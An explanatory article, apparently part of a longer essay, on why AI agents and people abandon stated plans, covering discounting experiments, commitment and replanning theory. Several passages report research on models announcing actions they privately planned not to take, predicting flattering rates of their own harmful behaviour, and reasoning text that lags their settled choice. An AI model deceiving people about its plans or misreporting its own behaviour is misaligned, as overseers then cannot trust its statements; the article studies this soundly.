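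All the models are small or more than a year old, and the researchers gave many of them personas intended to make waiting harder. At any given step, the odds of claiming were 8.65 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult, and 5.6 times as high for one playing an older person. An agent whose persona craved marshmallows had about four times the odds of one with no stated feelings about them. When the researchers removed the personas, almost every agent waited to the end. Most early claims therefore look like role-play, in which the model wrote what it expected the character to do.

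The agents' stated reasons for giving in changed over time. Of the agents that gave in during the first six steps, 42.6% mentioned an impulse or craving. Of those that gave in during the last six, 16.0% did, while 42.4% weighed costs and benefits and 19.7% mentioned tiredness or boredom. Language models don't get tired of waiting, and Bogdanov and colleagues think the models had most likely learned how people talk about self-control.

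Giving in does not by itself show that an agent has short foresight. The rules stated the final reward, so the agent didn't have to search for it. But suppose a patient agent considered only the next five steps and gave no value to anything later. For most of the task it would see only one marshmallow and be indifferent between eating it now and eating it a little later. Once the second marshmallow was within five steps, it would always wait.

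Impatience similarly implies that an agent willing to wait at the start should become more willing, because the first marshmallow is always available at once while the second gets closer with every step. Yet Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small gave in more often again during the last six steps, which neither short foresight nor present bias explains.

Chance could account for some of the claims. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and they did in this experiment, so the same input can lead to different actions. If an agent had a 1% chance of claiming by accident at each step, about 18% of runs would end early. A 1% chance can't be the whole explanation, because 6.2% of agents claimed at the first step.

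The researchers also found that 0.8% of early claims and 2.8% of late ones came with contradictory reasons, which supported both waiting and eating. Contradictions were more common when the reasoning contained more words such as "because", "if" and "but" (1.89% in the top quarter, against 0.43% in the bottom quarter). The researchers warn against treating elaborate reasoning as a sign of reliability. That is sensible advice, but the correlation is tiny (0.04) and partly built into the measure, because a contradiction such as "I should wait, but I'll eat it" already contains a reasoning word. The analysis also leaves out the agents that waited, so it can't show whether longer reasoning made giving in more likely. A separate comparison found that requiring agents to question themselves before acting raised the odds of claiming by 10%.

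### Money now or money later

Choices about money allow a more precise comparison with people. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. They summarised the answers with a discount rate k, where a delayed sum is worth its amount divided by (1 + k × days of delay).

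| | k | Value today of $100 in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.013 | $43 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $80 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | $86 |

By this measure the models are much more patient than people. But the researchers then kept today's sum and the delay fixed and searched for the later amount at which a model would change its answer. With this method, the median k for Qwen3-4B was 0.018, about seven times the questionnaire estimate. When the model reasoned first, it chose today's sum in 17 of the 27 cases even when the later amount was 20 times as large. In one case it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and its reasoning cited a possible immediate need for the money.

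Some answers hardly seem to reflect a preference. Playing a recovering heroin user, Qwen3-4B chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later sum was $925. Both times it gave almost identical reasons for taking the money today. Qwen3-8B, in the same role, chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately, explaining that the delay might help with impulse control.

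*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models' choices don't follow any regular pattern of discounting. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which required a larger premium for a longer delay, as a person would. Even for this model, turning written reasoning on or off changed the size of the premium it required.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the preference for money today as present bias. But in this questionnaire the smaller sum is always available today, so an agent that discounts steeply at a constant rate could give the same answers without reversing a plan. Testing for reversal requires offering the same two rewards when both are far in the future and again when both are near. No published study appears to have done this with language models.

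*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) describes a model that preferred 20 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, and kept choosing the earlier payment until it fell to 16 cents. Only the amount had changed, and a consistent agent would also switch once the earlier payment became small enough, so this was not a time-driven preference reversal. Asked why it had switched, the model mentioned hyperbolic discounting as a common human pattern, which sounds more like a textbook than a report of how the model chose.

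### Deadlines and the order of the options

The best evidence on newer models comes from another test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, which covered 30 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, sometimes with a deadline by which the money had to be useful. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the smaller payment arrives in time, and the strongest commercial models chose it in 95% to 100% of cases. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose it about half the time, and its answer depended almost entirely on which option came first in the question.

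The researchers doubt that the Claude models were reasoning about the deadline. The models took the smaller payment for every deadline under ten years and the larger one at ten years, which could reflect a simple cut-off. But a model that reasoned correctly would also switch at ten years, since that is when the larger payment arrives. Moving that payment to seven years would show whether the models then switch at seven.

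The order in which options are listed affects the choices of even some strong models. When the question gave no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later payment 94% of the time if it was listed second and 17% of the time if it was listed first. A researcher who changed the order between two dates might conclude that the model had reversed its preference. To account for this, *EconEvals* (2025) asks each question 20 times and swaps the options in half of the trials.

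A test for reversal would also need repeated trials. Suppose a model chooses £100 on day 12 over £60 on day 10 with a probability of 80%, whatever the current date. If a researcher asks once on day 0 and once on day 10, the two answers will differ 32% of the time, with half of the switches towards the £60 and half away from it. Present bias would produce more switches towards the £60 than away from it, so the researcher has to compare the number of switches in each direction.

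Even then, she could learn little about foresight from this choice, because the question already states both rewards. To test foresight, she would need something like the 5-or-8 game, with the larger reward several choices away, so that the model has to work out what it would get by waiting.

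## What a stated plan reveals about later behaviour

Suppose someone asks the agent, before the 5-or-8 game begins, what it will do at step 1. Its search covers only the current step and the next, so it sees the 5 but not the 8 and answers that it will take the 5. At step 1 it sees the 8 and waits. The agent truthfully reported the plan its search had produced, but its answer was a bad forecast. An observer would be wrong to conclude that the agent had lied or that its goals had changed.

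### Four causes of a mismatch

Short foresight is one reason an agent may not do what it said it would. Its preferences may also have changed because a reward became immediate or someone persuaded it. Its stated plan may never have matched how it makes decisions, because it didn't know how it would choose or was misleading the listener. Or it may choose partly at random, so it could act differently if the same situation arose twice.

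| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Short foresight | The agent states a different plan if it thinks for longer or hears about the later payoff |
| Changed preferences | More thinking doesn't change the stated plan, and the agent ranks the same fully described outcomes differently at the two times |
| Report that never matched | The mismatch remains when the agent acts straight after answering and the choice has no later consequences |
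| Random choice | The answer or the action varies when the same situation is repeated, and switches go in both directions |

The simplest check is to ask an agent what it would do in a single choice and then have it make that choice at once. The agent then has nothing further to foresee and no time for its preferences to change. If its choices still differ from its answers, mostly in one direction, this suggests that the answers were wrong from the start. It could also mean that the agent's preferences depend on how the choice is presented.

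Present bias doesn't always produce a mismatch. A sophisticated agent expects to give in and will say so if asked.

### Fitting values and foresight together

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to estimate several of these causes at once from an agent's choices. Their Preference-Behavior Model first describes what the agent values: its own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between the two, and an environmental outcome. It then describes how the agent turns those values into choices. The probability of choosing an action a is

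P(a) = (1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · p_full(a) + ω · p_one(a)] + ε/n.

Here ε is the probability that the agent picks at random among the n actions, and ω is the probability that it considers only the immediate result, in which case it chooses action a with probability p_one(a). Otherwise it plans to the end of the game, discounts each later round by a factor δ, and chooses a with probability p_full(a). Both probabilities are higher for actions with higher values, and a precision parameter sets how strongly value affects the choice. A final parameter captures any tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action.

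Suppose an agent takes the 5 in the 5-or-8 game. Steep discounting could explain this, because with δ = 0.6 the 8 is worth only 4.8. One-step planning could explain it too, since the agent would ignore the 8. If the experimenter raises the 8 to 10, its discounted value becomes 6, so the steep discounter waits but the one-step planner still takes the 5. Single-round games help identify random choice, because neither discounting nor planning matters in them.

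The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three social dilemmas, games where a player's interests can conflict with those of others. Each game lasted one to five rounds. In each round, the model and a scripted partner each received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10. The instructions included the rule the partner followed.

- **Public goods game:** each token a player contributes returns less than one token to that player but more than one to the pair.
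- **Collective-risk dilemma:** if the two players together contribute too little, they may lose some or all of the tokens they kept that round.
- **Common-pool resource dilemma:** players draw on a shared stock, which can collapse if they take too much.

The same models also completed a questionnaire with 15 sets of choices about dividing tokens between themselves, another person and environmental causes. When the models had no instructions about what to value, their answers implied that they put about as much weight on the other person's payoff as on their own. In the games, their weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero, and their weight on the environment was also lower than in the questionnaire.

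Abels and colleagues then used the questionnaire answers to predict the final round of each game. All three models earned more for themselves than predicted in all three games. Short foresight can't explain this, because nothing follows the final round. Random choice wouldn't so consistently favour the model's own payoff. Either the answers never matched how the models play, or the models' values differ between a questionnaire and a game.

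Explicit instructions brought models' questionnaire answers and their play closer together, but not in every game. Models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.945 out of 1 in the questionnaire and 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma, but only 0.423 in the common-pool game.

Abels and colleagues do not report the fitted values of ω or δ for each model, so their results don't show which model planned furthest ahead. The full model predicted new choices better than a perfect planner with fitted preferences did. But the perfect planner also made almost no random errors, so the improvement may have come from allowing for such errors. None of the comparisons removed only one-step planning.

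The preferences estimated from a model's play in one game generally matched those estimated from another game more closely than its questionnaire answers did, especially for the weights on money and the environment.

### Asking a model about itself

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the general principles they endorse with their decisions in specific situations.

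The gap between a model's stated values and its later choices depends partly on the form of the question. If researchers make a model choose between two values that matter equally to it, its answer is arbitrary and may not match its later choice. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that stated rankings agreed much better with later choices when models could give a neutral answer to the general questions. When models could also stay neutral in the concrete situations, many did so consistently, and the correlation between rankings and choices fell to around zero or below.

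In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models chose between tasks and then had to perform the ones they chose. They picked the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative.

A more direct test is to ask a model to predict its own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Each model predicted how often it would show a given behaviour in different situations, and the researchers correlated these predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear match, and 0 means the predictions were no guide to where the behaviour was more common.

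| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Model describes itself, given a general description | 0.04 |
| Model describes itself, given its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model reads the same record | 0.28 |
| Model describes itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model describes AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

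The models' predictions seem to reflect a rough picture of how AI systems behave, with little information specific to the model making the prediction. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given a general description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Some of the evaluations involved long interactions, which are hard to forecast from the opening situation. But predictions were also weak on four evaluations that required only a single response. Even with the exact questions in view, the average correlation on these four was 0.32 for the smaller models and 0.36 for the frontier models. Difficulty looking ahead is therefore not the main problem, at least in those four evaluations.

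Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The training improved some narrow self-predictions, but it also changed the models' behaviour, so a trained model could describe how it acted before training.

### Announcements that models do not intend to keep

A model may also announce one action while privately planning another. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated this from a later change of plan. Five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, saw everyone's announcements and then acted. In the games below, all five agents used the same model.

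How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of them in a game where five diners split a restaurant bill, but 15.3% in one where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort any player made. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in the effort game, but broke 61.9% in a game where everyone would lose unless someone volunteered to make a sacrifice.

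In the games with the most broken announcements, the private plan already contained the deviation more than 90% of the time, so the model had usually planned to deviate before speaking rather than discovering a better option afterwards. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the private plan is also only text that the model wrote, but in these games it predicted the action far better than the announcement did.

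In the volunteering game, by contrast, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements were part of its private plan. The rest may be changes of mind without being dynamically inconsistent, because the agents heard one another's announcements before acting. An agent that has offered to volunteer may reasonably withdraw after learning that someone else will do it. To show dynamic inconsistency, the researchers would need to know what the agent had planned to do in that case.

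Breaking an announcement doesn't show that an agent has selfish goals either. In the restaurant game, agents using Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4% of their announcements, typically by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. All five agents ended up better off than if everyone had ordered the expensive meal. Agents using GPT-5.2 broke their announcements about as often but ordered the expensive meal.

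Promises in other experiments were more reliable. In a contribution game in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Qwen had by far the highest rate of broken promises of any model, and it broke 13.3% of its 143 explicit promises. Misunderstanding can also make a statement unreliable. In one trial of *From Apology to Action* (2026), Claude described both players choosing Option A as cooperation, although Option A was defection.

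*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) assigned announcements to the models. Its results therefore show whether models keep commitments made on their behalf, not whether they follow their own stated plans.

### Writing a plan and carrying it out

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had agents write a plan for a task and then act one step at a time with the plan in view. A program checked whether each agent carried out every step in the order it had declared. Extra actions in between were allowed. These are the shares of runs that passed:

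| Task | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household chores (ALFWorld) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |

Agents usually departed from longer plans more often. On Mind2Web, Qwen kept to 31.5% of plans with four or five steps, 17.9% with six or seven, and 8.6% with eight to ten.

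Longer plans have more steps that can go wrong, which could explain this decline even if agents plan distant steps as reliably as near ones. If Qwen had a 77% chance of carrying out each step as declared, wherever it came in the plan, it would keep to about 31%, 18% and 10% of plans with lengths in the middle of those three ranges. These figures are close to the real ones. Oota and colleagues could test whether later steps are less reliable by counting departures at each position in plans of the same length.

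Many departures from a plan may also be sensible. An agent might plan to fetch a cup from a cupboard, find the cupboard empty, and get one from the sink instead. The program would count the plan as broken, even though the agent changed course because it had learned something new. A test for reversals would have to exclude such cases, or ask the agent beforehand what it would do if the cupboard were empty.

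Agents may also follow habits from training instead of the plan. Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 attempts at programming tasks by agents that were told to follow various plans or given no explicit plan. Without a plan, the agents fell back on routines learned in training, which were often incomplete or inconsistently applied. The researchers supplied the plans, so departures from them don't show that an agent abandoned a plan of its own. But if the same routines guide an agent that has written its own plan, that plan may never have described how the agent would act.

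### When the choice becomes fixed

A written plan would be easier to interpret if researchers knew when the agent had settled on its action. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in gpt-oss-20b, which had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9-by-9 grid. The model saw the whole grid before each move, so it received no new information while it reasoned.

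The researchers first used probes of the model's internal activity to estimate its beliefs about where it was on the grid, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They then used the moves it chose to infer how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the value the model loses by making its actual move instead of the best move given those estimated beliefs.

Suppose a probe gives an 80% chance that the model is in one cell and a 20% chance that it is in another. Moving up is worth 2 from the first cell and 0 from the second, while moving left is worth 1 from either. Moving up is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, so if the model moves left, its belief-action gap is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6.

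The model's moves became more consistent with its estimated beliefs and values after reasoning, as the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268. Surprisingly, the probes became less accurate. In situations they had not seen in training, they identified the model's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards.

But the inferred values are rough. On new positions, they predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The researchers also fitted the values to the model's own moves, so a better fit after reasoning would tend to reduce the gap even if the model had not become more consistent.

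The researchers got more direct evidence by interrupting the model's reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and making it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. Even when the model gave one move a probability above 90%, there was a 9% chance that its preference would change later.

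In the 753 decisions where the researchers could identify a written conclusion, the model's preference almost always stabilised first, typically 523 tokens before the model stated it. Someone reading the reasoning might therefore see a plan that the model will soon drop, or think the model is still deciding when its choice is already fixed.

Okcu and colleagues also asked the model about nearby walls, the key and the door at different points in its reasoning. The accuracy of its answers changed in only 14 of the 682 cases where its preferred move changed. The new preference therefore rarely came from correcting a mistake about its surroundings. The model may have looked further ahead, but the questions covered only the current position, so the answers couldn't show whether it had.

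In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered in a separate query that the way was blocked. Looking one step ahead would have been enough to avoid the wall.

The written reasoning still strongly influenced the choice. When the researchers added a sentence claiming that the model's second-choice move was correct, the model always switched if its probability of choosing the move it eventually made was below 70%. It switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. These results come from one model in one simple environment, but they suggest that asking an agent to write down its plan could change what it does.

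### Relying on a stated plan

Anyone who relies on an agent's plan should ask for it again at each step. An agent with a sliding horizon sees further past a choice as the choice gets nearer, so its later answers are better forecasts. In the 5-or-8 game, asking again at step 1 would reveal that the agent now intends to wait. Because asking may affect the choice, some runs should omit the question for comparison. Asking again offers little protection against deliberate deception, since the agents in Shi and colleagues' games made false announcements immediately before acting.

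It also helps to ask for the plan at several thinking budgets, including the one the agent will have when it acts. In the 5-or-8 game, the agent plans to take the 5 when it searches one step beyond the start, but plans to wait when it searches two. A plan that changes with the budget is provisional, but one that stays the same is less likely to fail because of short foresight. An important consequence could still lie beyond the reach of the largest budget tested. With a language model, repeated trials at each budget are needed to separate its effect from chance.

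A single reversal is weak evidence that an agent's goals have changed. Suppose 10% of agents have changed goals, and 60% of those would reverse a given plan. Among the rest, 30% would reverse it because of short foresight or chance. After seeing one agent reverse, an observer should raise the probability that its goals have changed from 10% to about 18%.

Repeating the same test doesn't solve this problem. A short-sighted agent with no memory of earlier rounds will make the same plan and drop it every time it plays the 5-or-8 game. Repetition can rule out chance, but the observer has to vary the task to rule out short foresight, for example by putting all the rewards within the agent's view from the start.

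## When to keep to a plan and when to replan

An agent that drops its plans can lose money to anyone who sees further ahead. Suppose the rewards in the 5-or-8 game are sums of money and a trader approaches the agent at step 0. The agent plans to take the 5 and sees no reward for waiting, so it accepts 0.1 from the trader for the option to wait. At step 1 the agent sees the 8. Waiting is now worth 3 more than taking the 5, so the agent buys the option back for 2.9. It ends with 8 + 0.1 − 2.9 = 5.2, and the trader has made 2.8.

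Philosophers use a similar argument, the money pump, against preferences that run in a circle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar each time he trades for one he prefers. After three trades he has his original computer and three dollars less, and the trader can begin again. In the 5-or-8 game the trader can do this only once, because from step 1 the agent can see both rewards.

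A sliding horizon can lead to a longer series of losses. In Lattimore and Hutter's growing-reward environment, an agent with a two-step horizon keeps putting off a reward that rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. A trader could charge the agent up to 1/6 for the first postponement, up to 1/12 for the second, and up to 1/2 in total, and the agent would never collect the reward.

### Whether the change of plan is the mistake

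The trader's profit doesn't show that the agent should have kept its plan. These are the agent's final totals in the 5-or-8 game:

| Agent | No trader | With the trader |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its first plan | 5 | 5.1 |
| Replans at step 1 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Sees both rewards from the start | 8 | 8 |

Even after the trader has exploited it, the agent that replans does slightly better than the one that keeps its plan. Its mistake was to assign no value to the option to wait.

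Present bias is different because the agent's later choice is no better informed than her original plan. The woman who plans on day 0 to wait for £100 on day 12 sells for a penny her option to take £60 on day 10, since she doesn't expect to use it. On day 10 she sees no more than she did on day 0, but she now values the £60 at 60 and the £100 at only 33.3. She therefore pays £26 to get the option back, takes the £60, and is left with about £34. Keeping to her plan would have given her £100 two days later.

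A short-sighted agent that changes course after it has begun to act can still end up worse off than if it had never started the plan. The chess program that gave up one pawn to try to save its bishop, and then kept the other pawn, lost 4 points, when it could have lost only the bishop, worth 3. But if it had carried out its plan, it would have lost the bishop and both pawns, worth 5. Deeper search can also mislead, as it did in the artificial games that Beal, Nau and Pearl studied. So a later judgment deserves more trust than an earlier one only where looking further improves the estimate.

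### Binding the later choice

The most direct remedy is to remove the later choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a workplace scheme that starts in a month, moves part of each pay cheque into a retirement fund, and requires a month's notice to leave. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Odysseus and a worker who joins the scheme both know what will tempt them and what will follow if they give in.

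The agent in the 5-or-8 game doesn't know this. If it binds itself at step 0 to take the 5, it prevents the reversal and gets 5 instead of 8. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) raises a related objection for worlds where chance plays a part. Events may diverge from what the agent expected when it committed, and this gets worse with longer plans.

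Binding itself to a plan makes more sense for an agent that will have less time to think later. Suppose a climber plans her route at home and looks 20 steps ahead, so her choice for step 5 takes into account the 15 steps after it. If cold and hurry let her look only 3 steps ahead when she reaches step 5, she should probably keep to her plan. An agent with a constant search depth is never in this position, because it always sees further past a choice when it reaches it than it did when planning.

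### Treating later selves as players

Strotz's sophisticated agent can't bind herself, so she looks for a plan that she will want to carry out. He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, state the condition for such a plan, which economists call an intrapersonal equilibrium. At every time t and in every situation x, the planned action is the a that maximises

J(t, x; a now, then the plan).

J is the agent's own judgement, at that time, of everything that follows. As in Lattimore and Hutter's version, she treats her later selves as separate players and picks the best response to what they will do. If the number of decisions is finite, she can work backwards from the last one.

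For example, an investor scores her prospects by their average minus a tenth of their variance. A coin toss will leave her with £10 or nothing, and if she wins the £10 she can accept a further £2. Before the toss, a plan to refuse the £2 has an average of 5 and a variance of 25, for a score of 2.5. A plan to accept it has an average of 6 and a variance of 36, for a score of 2.4. She therefore plans to refuse the £2, because it would widen the gap between winning and losing. Once she has won, neither choice has any variance, so she accepts it. A consistent planner starts with that last choice, notes that she will accept the £2, and makes any earlier decisions on that basis.

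Lesmana and Pun bring this method into reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Standard algorithms repeatedly replace a policy's actions with better ones, relying on a theorem that each replacement improves the policy. The theorem can fail when the agent's standards change over time, because an improvement by today's standard may be a loss by tomorrow's. Their backward policy iteration works from the last decision to the first, comparing actions at each date while holding the later policy fixed. They prove that it reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy that no later self has a reason to leave, and test it on an investment problem with a variance term.

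Their method assumes that an agent aware of its inconsistency knows from the start what causes it. This is reasonable for the investor, who knows her own scoring rule, but it fails for a short-sighted agent. To predict its move at step 1 of the 5-or-8 game, the agent would have to run its step-1 search at step 0, and so see as far as step 2. In general, an agent needs a depth of k + j to simulate a search of depth k that starts j steps ahead. An agent with that depth would also have it at the later step, so its later search would again reach further than it could simulate. The agent can learn from experience what it tends to do, as Jehiel's players did, but they didn't learn what they would gain by doing it.

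Predicting its own choices perfectly may not help an agent. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, cited by He and Zhou, describe a sophisticated person with present bias, who foresees her own future choices. She takes an immediate reward too early and does worse in the long run than a naive person, who expects to be patient later. Suppose a reward grows from 4 to 6, 10 and 16 over four days, each person can take it once, and each gives later rewards half weight. The naive person plans to wait for 16 but takes 10 on day three, when 16 is worth only 8 to her. The sophisticated person foresees that she would also take 10 on day three. On day two that 10 would be worth only 5 to her, so she would take 6 instead. She foresees this too, so she takes 4 on day one, when the 6 is worth only 3 to her.

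| Day | Reward | Naive agent compares it with | Sophisticated agent compares it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 (half of 16), waits | 3 (half of 6), takes the 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 8, waits | 5 (half of 10), would take the 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 8, takes the 10 | 8, would take the 10 |

The sophisticated agent knows that she would give in on day 3, so she sees no point in holding out on day 2, and therefore none on day 1. She gives in on day 1 and gets 4. The naive agent wrongly believes that she will last until day 4, so she holds out until day 3 and gets 10.

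### Keeping the plan on principle

McClennen's resolute agent doesn't need to bind herself in advance or predict her later choices, because she treats having made the plan as a reason to carry it out. In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek compares her with the other types in a decision tree where the agent can take B at once or go on to a choice between A and C. The agent prefers A when all three are available, but prefers C to A when only those two are left. She also prefers B to C.

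One of Verbeek's examples shows how someone could come to have such preferences. An agent chooses among lotteries whose outcomes depend on which of three events occurs, and she has no idea how likely each event is. She picks the lottery with the smallest possible regret, meaning the difference between what she gets and the most she could have got in the same event.

| Option | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Largest regret, all three available | Largest regret, only A and C left |
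|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | 8 | 8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | 9 | |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | 10 | 6 |

The agent's decision rule never changes and she sees the whole decision tree, yet she reverses her plan because B no longer counts in her regret once it is unavailable. A naive agent continues, planning to take A, but ends up with C. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes B. A resolute agent continues and takes A, which is the best of the three by the standard she started with.

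Verbeek doubts that this success settles the matter. When this agent compares the outcomes in pairs, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so it has no best outcome to secure by being resolute. He also notes that McClennen himself claims an advantage for resolute choice only when the earlier and later selves can agree on what is best.

In the 5-or-8 game, the two selves would agree to wait once both had seen the 8, so McClennen's own restriction doesn't support an agent that sticks to the 5. Sticking to the plan can do more harm in the game where the agent plans to take 3 and then discovers an unavoidable loss of 10. If it carries out that plan on principle, it loses 7.

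The philosopher Michael Bratman proposed a different test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a no-regret condition. Other things equal, a planner should avoid changing her plan in ways she will regret when it is over. Someone who spends her retirement savings early will probably regret it, whereas the agent that waits for the 8 won't. The condition therefore distinguishes temptation from better foresight, at least when the planner can tell what she will regret. If the 8 is followed by an unavoidable loss of 10 that the agent can't yet foresee, the agent will wait and regret waiting.

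The case for resoluteness is stronger when neither of two courses is clearly better. The Encyclopedia takes an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which Abraham sets out to sacrifice Isaac and turns back at the foot of the mountain. Obeying God and saving his son are so different that he could reasonably choose either. But turning back halfway is worse than never having set out, because it has already damaged his son's trust. A planner who keeps to her first choice unless she finds something wrong with it avoids the harm of abandoning a plan halfway for one that is no better.

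It can also help to be known as someone who keeps to plans. In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a billionaire will give you a million dollars if you intend tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin will make you ill for a day, and you'll have the money before it is time to drink. If you know that you drop plans once they stop being useful, you will find it hard to form the intention. McClennen concludes that it is rational to drink the toxin, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

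### Keeping options open

Short-sighted agents can also protect themselves by valuing freedom of choice. The economist David Kreps formalized this idea in 1979 with an agent who ranks menus, or sets of options, before choosing from one later. She may prefer a menu that contains both X and Y to either option alone, even if she would pick X today. Kreps showed that, under fairly mild conditions, such an agent behaves as if she were unsure what she will want, and she doesn't have to specify what might change her mind.

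The agent in the 5-or-8 game knows its preferences but can't predict what it will see later. If one in ten of the options it thought worthless in the past turned out to be worth 3, it should ask at least 0.3 for any such option, so it would refuse the trader's offer of 0.1.

That price is fair only if the offers come at random. A trader who sees further ahead than the agent will bid for exactly the options worth having, and could buy one for 0.4 and sell it back for 2.9. The agent should therefore treat an offer for an option that looks worthless as evidence that the option has value the agent cannot foresee.

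An agent can also lose by keeping its options open. If it gives up 0.4 in value to preserve each option, and the options are worth 0.3 on average, it loses an average of 0.1 per option.

### Plans that save thought

A plan can serve as a forecast or a promise, as it does in all these remedies, but it is also a way to avoid thinking. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) starts from the fact that thinking takes time, during which the world can change. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting doesn't need to keep asking what to do that afternoon. She works out how to get there, ignores options that would clash with the meeting, and makes other arrangements on the assumption that she'll be there.

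They argue that such plans should be incomplete, because details about the distant future are often not worth settling. A person can decide to buy a book and leave open which route to take to the shop and whether to pay by card. Incomplete plans also lead to fewer reversals, since an agent can't reverse a decision it hasn't made. In Diasakos's first tree, for instance, the agent could plan to go Middle and then Up, and leave the choice between the unseen 20 and 5 until it reaches that point.

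Bratman and colleagues turned the account into a design for an artificial agent. A compatibility filter throws out new options that conflict with the agent's plans, so that it never has to weigh them. A second mechanism, the filter override, lets some of these options through if they meet conditions that the designer has set. The agent then deliberates about whether to change its plan. For an option that conflicts with the plan, there are four possible results:

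| | Deliberation would change the plan | Deliberation would not change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The override lets the option through | the agent changes course | the agent thinks for nothing |
| The filter blocks the option | the agent misses an opportunity | the agent saves time |

If the rule that tells an agent when to reconsider its plan is too sensitive, the agent will often spend time deliberating only to keep the plan it had. If the rule is too strict, the agent will miss chances to switch to a better plan. Even when reconsidering does lead to a better plan, the time spent deliberating may outweigh the improvement.

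The override has to take much less effort than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate every time. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, points out that it must therefore be an imperfect guide to what deliberation would decide, since a perfect one would make deliberation unnecessary. He considers earlier proposals either too closely tied to one task or too demanding to compute, and suggests that an agent reconsider whenever a conflicting prospect is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can check with almost no effort. In his example, you have booked a trip to New York to see a musical when one of your favourite artists announces a concert near home. You notice the name without effort, and then deliberate about whether the concert is worth giving up the train tickets and the hotel.

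In the 5-or-8 game, an agent with only the filter would discard waiting as incompatible with its plan and never consider the 8. It would be consistent but get only 5. A rule such as "reconsider if a reward above 7 comes into view" would take little computation and get it the 8. The rule wouldn't help the agent that plans to take 3 and then lose 10, because its alternative is to finish with nothing, which offers no reward to trigger the rule. An override for short-sighted agents would also have to check the current plan for losses that have just come into view.

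### Bold and cautious agents

In *Introducing The Tileworld* (1990), Pollack and Marc Ringuette describe Tileworld, a simulated world they built to test how readily an agent should reconsider its plans. The agent carries tiles across a grid to fill holes, which appear and disappear while it plans and moves. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy to depend on the environment.

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compares bold agents, which finish one plan before making another, with cautious agents, which often stop to reconsider. It tests them in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid that changes while the agents act. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly. Cautious agents could do better when it changed quickly, provided that planning took little time.

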